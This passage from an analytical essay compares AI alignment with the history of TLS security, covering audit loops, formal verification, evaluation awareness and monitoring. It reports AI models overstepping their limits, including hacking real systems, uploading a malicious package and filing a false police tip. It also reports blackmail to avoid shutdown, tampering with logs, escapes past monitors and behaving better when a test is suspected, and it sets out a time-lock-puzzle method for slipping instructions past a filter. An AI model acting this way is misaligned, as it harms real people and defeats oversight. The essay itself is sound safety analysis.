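Whether people face a first critical try therefore depends partly on policy. Governments and companies may avoid the unilateral form altogether by keeping any single system from becoming strong enough to take over. If agents misbehaved one at a time, people could deal with each case before the next began, much as engineers dealt with one attack on TLS at a time.

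Carlsmith also argues that having only one chance is not frightening in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but the risk is tiny. Engineers have sometimes done difficult things, such as landing people on the Moon, on the first attempt because they had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. He therefore separates the claim that there will be a first critical try from the claim that safer conditions cannot teach enough, and he considers the second a core part of the worry.

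### Space probes and second chances

In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a long post about irretrievability, by which he meant the impossibility of going back to correct a mistake. He denied ever having said that researchers should ignore experiments and rely on pure theory. He argued that a project can allow many small corrections and still have only one chance overall.

One of his examples was Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Its designers could not visit it to make repairs, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, and engineers never regained contact. Being able to send updates had not made the lander as easy to fix as a car, because a faulty update could destroy that ability. The engineers had lost control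 of the repair, which was one of the conditions for recovering from a failure of TLS.

Mars Observer shows the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with the $813 million probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded in the pipes. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it had not reproduced that combination of conditions on the ground.

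Yudkowsky argued that the step from AI systems that could not defeat humanity to ones that could is larger than the step from a test chamber to space, and that it also changes the incentives. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion, because a dishonest person has good reason to repay the ten.

One reader of the post objected that wars also allow no second attempt but usually have a winner, so having a single chance does not make failure likely. Another asked whether an AI system that tried to seize power would face the same difficulty, since a failed attempt might lead people to shut such systems down. The first reader doubted that a failed attempt would bring lasting precautions. Some of Yudkowsky's critics agreed that there would be a first critical try but thought the real question was how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will carry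 over, which analogies with spacecraft cannot measure.

The analogies do show that being able to update AI systems does not guarantee that their failures will be recoverable. Viking's engineers could update their probe, but they lost that ability when they needed it most. However, the space probes failed by accident, and NASA launched each of them as a finished machine. AI developers can study each generation of models before they build the next, an advantage that engineers did not have once a probe was on its way to Mars.

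### Auditing, rewinding and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, is an explicit defence of trial and error. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay assumes that researchers will not have a deep understanding of alignment before AI systems reach the level of human experts. It proposes a loop:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
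2. They audit it at several stages, for instance by examining its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause.
4. They rewind the training to before the problem began, change it and train the model again.
5. They repeat this until no warning signs remain. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change the plan and explain why alignment seems so difficult.
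6. They release the model gradually and monitor it, returning to step 3 if they see new warning signs.

Much of this happens before release, so the proposal resembles the process behind TLS 1.3 more than the earlier practice of repairing versions already in use. It depends on two hypotheses: that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model that passes is very likely to be aligned.

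The second hypothesis is harder to check. Suppose the audits always pass an aligned model and miss one misaligned model in 100. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, then out of 10,000 attempts, 5,000 aligned models and 50 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes is about 99 per cent likely to be aligned. If 99 per cent of attempts produce a misaligned model, 100 aligned models and 99 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes is only about 50 per cent likely to be aligned. A long run of models failing the audits suggests that the developers are in the second situation, which makes an eventual pass much less reassuring.

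Repetition can also make the audits less reliable. Each time developers change the training in response to a warning sign, they may select for models that avoid the warning sign without being better aligned. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and says it depends on the number and variety of the checks. It thinks developers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times if they had excellent versions of all the proposed methods. If they had only two or three methods and bad luck, a handful of rounds might produce a misaligned model that passes the audits.

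The essay's main safeguard is therefore about half a dozen largely independent checks. If each of six checks missed one misaligned model in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one such model in a million would get past them all. Coral's objection to the seven hidden keys applies here, because one cause could defeat several checks at once. For example, a model that recognises tests might pass every check that depends on its behaviour. To look for such common weaknesses, Anthropic proposes that researchers build misaligned models designed to pass all the checks. If they succeed, the checks need improvement, but if they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because they cannot try every kind of misaligned model.

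Anthropic does not extend the argument to systems that reason much better than people. It expects existing alignment methods to work less well on these systems, and thinks the systems might find ways past the checks that no human tester would discover. It hopes that by then, well-aligned systems at the level of human experts will be doing much of the safety research. The proposal is therefore meant only to get developers safely to that stage.

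### Cat and mouse, or proof

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, are more sceptical of patching. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* compares safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests, to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in computer security. Somebody finds a wording that gets round the training, the developers block it, and somebody finds another. New attacks are very easy to make, while each defence takes a lot of work and protects poorly against other attacks.

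The researchers draw their parallels from several parts of computer security, but not from TLS. The closest parallel is with memory bugs, which let an attacker overwrite parts of a running program. C and C++ programmers have fought these bugs for decades without eliminating them. Other languages, such as Rust, avoid most of them by blocking code that could cause them from compiling or running. Another parallel is with malicious software that behaves innocently when it detects that it is on an analyst's simulated computer. An AI system might likewise behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

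Williams-King and colleagues consider formal methods essential for systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Formal methods are mathematical techniques that give strict or probabilistic guarantees. The paper cites NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and achieved about 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in total. At the rate it gives for ordinary professional software, the program would have had between 6,000 and 20,000.

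In one approach they describe, an AI system would have to prove that a proposed action is harmless, and a simple program would check the proof. A valid proof stays valid however intelligent the system is. Defining "harmless" mathematically is difficult, and the researchers concede that human intentions are hard to formalise. An alternative is to estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm and act only when that limit is low enough.

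TLS 1.3 had the advantage here, because its designers could state precisely that an attacker must not learn a session key. Even so, attackers repeatedly got around correct theorems about TLS by using something the theorems did not model, such as the time a server took to reply. The comparison supports the researchers' case for designing systems to be secure from the start more strongly than it supports relying on proof.

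### Alignment as aviation safety

In 2026 the economics blogger Nicholas Decker defended the iterate-and-patch view in *AI Alignment is the Default*. He was criticising AI 2040, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the existing systems to study alignment. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. If metal fatigue destroys an engine, regulators require inspections for it. Engineers also test new designs, add backup systems and watch for signs of trouble. Nobody works out in advance how to keep flying saucers from crashing, but if someone invents them, he argues, engineers will make them safe by the same methods.

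Decker thinks that theorising about systems that do not yet exist is largely wasted effort. He says that people who discussed AI in the 2000s identified the basic problem but imagined a hand-written program and did not foresee machine learning. He also sees no fundamental difference between training a model to write working code and training it not to kill people, and he expects AI systems to monitor one another.

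A reader answered that AI 2040 proposes using the pause to experiment on highly capable systems built with the same techniques as their successors, not just to work on theory. The reader added that when training improves a model's behaviour, nobody can tell whether the model has adopted its developers' goals or only learned what they expect to see. Another reader pointed out that aviation has had intelligent enemies too. Before 11 September 2001, hijacking procedures were based on the assumption that hijackers wanted to land and negotiate. The attackers exploited that assumption, which inspections for metal fatigue could not have revealed.

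Scott Alexander developed the same objection on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He imagined Decker as the slave of slow, dim-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. Decker soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength, and they don't fear a revolt because beatings have cured every problem so far. Decker would obey while the demons could punish him and rebel once they could not, so Alexander asks why the same method should work on AI systems.

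The story shows how correction can appear to succeed without changing what an agent wants. But it depends on the agent wanting something different to begin with, which Decker doubts. Alexander supported this premise with an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI worked together to cheat and broke into another company's systems. He still placed AI systems between aircraft and people. He also acknowledged research suggesting that bad behaviour learned in one kind of training does not immediately spread to other situations, and called this great news.

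### Whether weaker systems give enough warning

The participants mainly disagree about whether dangerous faults will appear first in systems too weak to do irreversible harm, and whether repairs that work on those systems will keep working on stronger ones. The iterate-and-patch view depends on both being true.

The first part can hold without the second. Suppose a weak model lies so clumsily that its developers catch it, and they train it until they find no more lies. The fault appeared early, as they had hoped. But the next model may be honest, or it may lie only when nobody can check, and their tests would give the same results either way. The first part can also fail. A system that would seize power only if it expected to succeed has no reason to try while it is weak, so there may be no early fault to repair.

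Christiano and Pope expect more warning than this. Christiano argues that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which would weed out systems that hide their abilities. People should therefore see slightly weaker versions of any dangerous ability first. He also expects developers to keep training models as the models become more intelligent, so no method has to survive a sudden jump from weak systems to strong ones. Pope observes that new ways of making models more capable have usually worked with existing alignment techniques, and he expects the remaining difficulties to be ordinary engineering problems.

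These are good reasons to expect abilities to grow visibly, but they are weaker evidence about motives. A model could become more capable in small steps and still change its behaviour abruptly when it first concludes that it could get away with misbehaving. Yudkowsky's lender faces this problem even if the sums increase gradually, because the borrower can wait for a loan worth stealing. The lender is better off if dishonest borrowers are impatient or bad at judging their chances, since some will then steal small sums and reveal themselves. Similarly, AI developers benefit if models misbehave before becoming competent enough to hide it.

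Yudkowsky (2016) had already worried that nobody might be able to settle this disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". If simple learning systems misbehaved, he wrote, an optimist could reply that greater predictive power would fix the problem. Even if the optimist was right, the world might end first. Good behaviour in simple systems is just as hard to interpret, because a pessimist can say the systems are too weak to show the fault. Developers can still test the premise in part by checking whether a repair made to one generation of models holds in the next. Each success makes the premise more credible for systems of similar ability, but gives the least evidence about the first system strong enough to make a failure permanent.

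## Where AI alignment resembles TLS and where it differs

AI developers can replace a faulty model much faster than engineers replaced faulty versions of TLS, but they have more trouble detecting the faults. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 did little lasting harm, partly because the models involved did not hide what they were doing or resist being stopped. Developers cannot count on stronger systems to behave the same way.

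### Tests that a model may recognise

A TLS server responds to a researcher's scanner the same way it responds to an attacker, so the researchers who scanned the web for Bleichenbacher's flaw could trust their results. AI developers test a model in staged situations before release and count how often it misbehaves. That count predicts the model's behaviour in real use only if the model acts the same way there as it did in the tests.

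The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor a model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

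Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in half of its other runs. If it suspects a test in 96 of 100 test runs, the testers will see about two failures and estimate a failure rate of 2 per cent. In real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 50 per cent.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, so the AISI figure alone does not show that the results were misleading. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's audits, in which reviewers looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The reviewers connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not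 report whether the choices became better or worse.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a direct experiment with another Anthropic model, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the chart covers a single task, so it is only suggestive.

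Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI hacking exercise, and its written reasoning often described them as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

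### What developers found, and how long it took

In the exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model tried to slip malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no harm outside the test.

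Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of models doing hacking exercises and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

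Researchers who looked for early use of Heartbleed had much less evidence than AI companies have when they keep full transcripts. Those companies can review almost everything a model did on their own machines, but the January incident still took seven months to come to light.

A smaller case took less time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

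Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things or entering personal data, but did not mention forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a Philadelphia police form to say that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

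Developers therefore did notice and publish real failures. But these were comparatively easy to find, because the models left full records and, in the four hacking incidents, never tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When its staff checked whether newer monitors would have caught the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen did so reliably. One that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

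AISI measured how easily models can evade a monitor that sees only their actions. In the weakest of several simulated enclosures, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards.

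Reading a model's reasoning helps less if the model needs to write less of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become even harder to monitor.

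### What kept the harm small

In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 was given an exercise it could not complete within its simulated network, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. It found a disposable email service, registered an account with PyPI (where programmers get most Python software) and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

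The incidents harmed far fewer people than the DigiNotar breach. Each was also limited because a single copy of the model was pursuing one exercise and stopped when the exercise ended. Anthropic found no sign that copies coordinated or had goals beyond the task.

Those limits would disappear if a model copied itself to computers its developers did not control, because ending the exercise would no longer end the attack. They would also disappear if the same fault affected many copies at once. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault can be as widespread as Heartbleed, which affected many websites because they used OpenSSL. Heartbleed caused harm only when somebody exploited it, but a faulty AI agent can cause harm on its own. A single action, such as helping to release a dangerous pathogen, could do unbounded harm even if the developers switched the model off a minute later.

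Developers choose how much access a model gets, and can extend it gradually as they learn how the model behaves. This is an advantage over TLS, which had to protect bank accounts from the start. But the access that makes agents useful, such as permission to write software, send messages and spend money, also makes their failures harder to contain.

### Withdrawing a faulty model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users, and began to withdraw it three days later. By contrast, the IETF took 15 years to retire TLS 1.0 after publishing its successor.

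Speed depends on the company's willingness to act. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, users complained so strongly that OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. Similarly, operators kept old versions of TLS because they did not want to lose visitors. Withdrawing a model that runs hospital or government systems would be harder than withdrawing a chatbot.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, nobody can withdraw the model. Anyone can keep a copy, run it without supervision, or retrain it to remove its refusals. The closest equivalents in TLS are old devices that never receive updates. But the owner of a vulnerable printer would normally welcome a fix, while someone who keeps an old model to misuse it wants the flaw to remain.

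An advantage of publishing weights is that outside researchers can examine the model itself, much as they could read the TLS specification and the source code of OpenSSL. A developer could get some of this benefit without an irreversible release by giving selected researchers access to the weights on its own machines.

### Whether the system could resist

Unlike TLS, an AI model can object to its own replacement, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did in tests in 2025. While working in a simulated company, the model learned from emails that somebody planned to shut it down and that an executive was having an affair. In one run it threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of the scenarios tested, and comparable behaviour in other companies' models.

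The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In newer tests, models altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript, and coached a person who was acting on their behalf. Some were trying to protect another model. This resembles the history of padding oracles, in which a repair stopped the known attack and researchers then found another. Newer models may also pass the blackmail tests because they recognise them as tests.

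OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal computing work. Their written reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had managed to falsify it. DigiNotar's intruder also altered logs, but browser makers had a means of repair that the intruder could not touch. AI developers need a means of repair that their models cannot touch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, introduced after the company's own incidents, that looks for escape attempts, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier works without the model's cooperation, but only if it recognises what the model is doing.

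There is some evidence that current models will stop on their own. An internal research model that had broken into other people's accounts ended its attack as soon as it realised the accounts were real. But when Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model kept attacking in most cases.

### Months instead of years

For four of five well-documented TLS flaws, ten to nineteen years passed between the first warning and a practical attack. AI developers have much less time before a new model makes what they learned about the last one outdated. Anthropic disclosed the attack by Mythos 5 at the end of July 2026, was testing Mythos 5.1 by early September, and had released Mythos 5.2 by mid-November.

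Let d be the time it takes to detect a fault, r the time to find a repair, and g the time until the next model. The repair can reach the next model before release only if

d + r < g

The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took seven months to detect (d). By then, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had attacked real systems too. New models were arriving about every two months, so even an instant repair would have come several models late. This delay is tolerable as long as people can recover from each of those models' failures, but it would matter a great deal if one of them were the first that could do irreversible harm.

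Short intervals between models also help, because developers do not have to wait a decade to apply a lesson in the next version. One improvement reached users faster than any change to the TLS standard did. In Anthropic's simulated replica of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

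The result is still less reassuring than a software patch. The newer models misbehaved only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so they might behave differently on the real internet. A programmer who fixes OpenSSL can point to the faulty line and show that it is gone, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It suspects that changes to training caused the improvement and has some evidence for this.

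AI speeds up defence as well. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts would need more than 75 working years to read them all. British government testers reported in 2025 that the time they took to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. AI models also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and the models' developers warned the American government before any known attack. But defenders who use AI to check AI need a trustworthy checker, and the checker may share the faults of the model it checks.

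### What a proof about a neural network would need

Researchers could attack the drafts of TLS 1.3 before release because they had a definite specification to study. The standard, about 160 pages long, listed the messages in order, described the attacker and stated the properties the handshake should have. Two honest programs that follow it behave the same way, so a proof about the design applies to both.

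A language model has no such document. Its program is short, but its behaviour depends on many billions of numbers set by training rather than by a person. Researchers have proved limited properties of small networks. In 2017, for example, a team proved properties of the advice that 300-neuron networks give unmanned aircraft for avoiding collisions. Engineers could express each property as a range of inputs and a range of permitted outputs, but nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its users" in that form. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, add that proofs about neural networks are difficult because the networks are highly non-linear models of often chaotic processes, such as human behaviour.

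In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that try to supply the missing parts. Each needs a world model that describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will meet the specification. Some versions require no proof about the network itself, because the verifier checks each plan before it is carried out.

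Suppose an AI system controls a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water and now contains 80. According to the world model, at most 15 units flow in each day. The specification forbids the level from rising above 100. The system proposes to release 5 units a day, so the level can rise by at most 10 a day. The verifier can approve this plan for two days but not for three. That decision is right if the world model is correct.

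The guarantee depends largely on that proviso. The proof does not cover a landslide that pushes water into the reservoir, or a system that persuades an engineer to recalibrate the gauge. Proofs about TLS had similar gaps, and the world outside a reservoir's control room is much harder to model than a handshake. Dung and Mai point out that a mathematical guarantee may rest on too narrow a definition of safety, and that a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, and least promising for a general-purpose assistant.

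### What an outside filter cannot do

A simpler safeguard is to filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters cannot always work. The main proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

One kind of puzzle uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes. The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. If n is 3,233, the results begin 4, 16, 256, 876, and the twentieth is 1,547. Someone who knows only n has to do all twenty squarings in order, but someone who also knows that n is 53 × 61 can work out that the twentieth result equals the eighth and stop after eight. With primes of realistic size, the puzzle's maker needs a few thousand steps where everyone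 else may need billions. The final number can be used as a key to encrypt a message.

The attack on the filter then works as follows:

1. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle. To anyone who has not solved it, the puzzle looks like random bits.
2. The attacker writes an innocent-looking request. Any request leaves many choices open, such as whether to begin with "Please explain" or "Could you tell me", and the attacker uses the bits of the puzzle to make these choices.
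3. The filter sees an ordinary request. It does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this request from a harmless one.
4. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, and that it has no access to the model's internals. The filter must also let most innocent requests through, which rules out simply blocking everything. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a slower and more powerful filter fails. A separate theorem about answers shows that for any model there is another whose outputs are harmful by some standard but indistinguishable from the first model's, even to a filter that runs longer than the model.

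These results show that such models can exist, but not that training produces them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. BEAST, which came long after the first warnings about CBC mode, supports their point. Still, the theorem can't be used to predict how often a particular filter will fail, and Anthropic's live monitors caught the incidents they had to catch.

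The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that an outside filter that uses little compute can make any model safe. A verifier like the reservoir one avoids this limit by rejecting every plan that comes without a proof, including many harmless ones. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that can examine the model's internal workings.

### Safeguards that fail together

Because each safeguard is weak, developers usually add more. Extra safeguards, like the half-dozen checks in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, help only if they fail in different circumstances.

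Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one:

- developers are unwilling to pay for safety in money or performance
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it
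- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them against written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
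| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A new kind of system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The three techniques at the top of the table take the least effort and sacrifice the least performance today, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Every condition that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two, so combining them adds little protection. The last two techniques have fewer weaknesses but take so much effort, or reduce performance so much, that competing companies may not adopt them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because most of the conditions that threaten one do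 not threaten the other. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai based their numbers on argument, not experiments, and counted a slight vulnerability the same as a fatal one. They call their analysis exploratory. The general problem also occurred in TLS, where many servers failed together because they ran the same library or shared a key. The hybrid key exchange differs because its designers can state exactly what an attacker would have to break. Alignment researchers cannot yet state this for any pair of techniques.

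Anthropic's four incidents show how one mistake can defeat several precautions. The same outside partner had built all the exercises and left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no connection. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, so the models' own judgement was almost the only precaution left. Anthropic believes the partner would have prevented all four incidents by isolating the exercises properly, a precaution that does not depend on a model's beliefs or goals.
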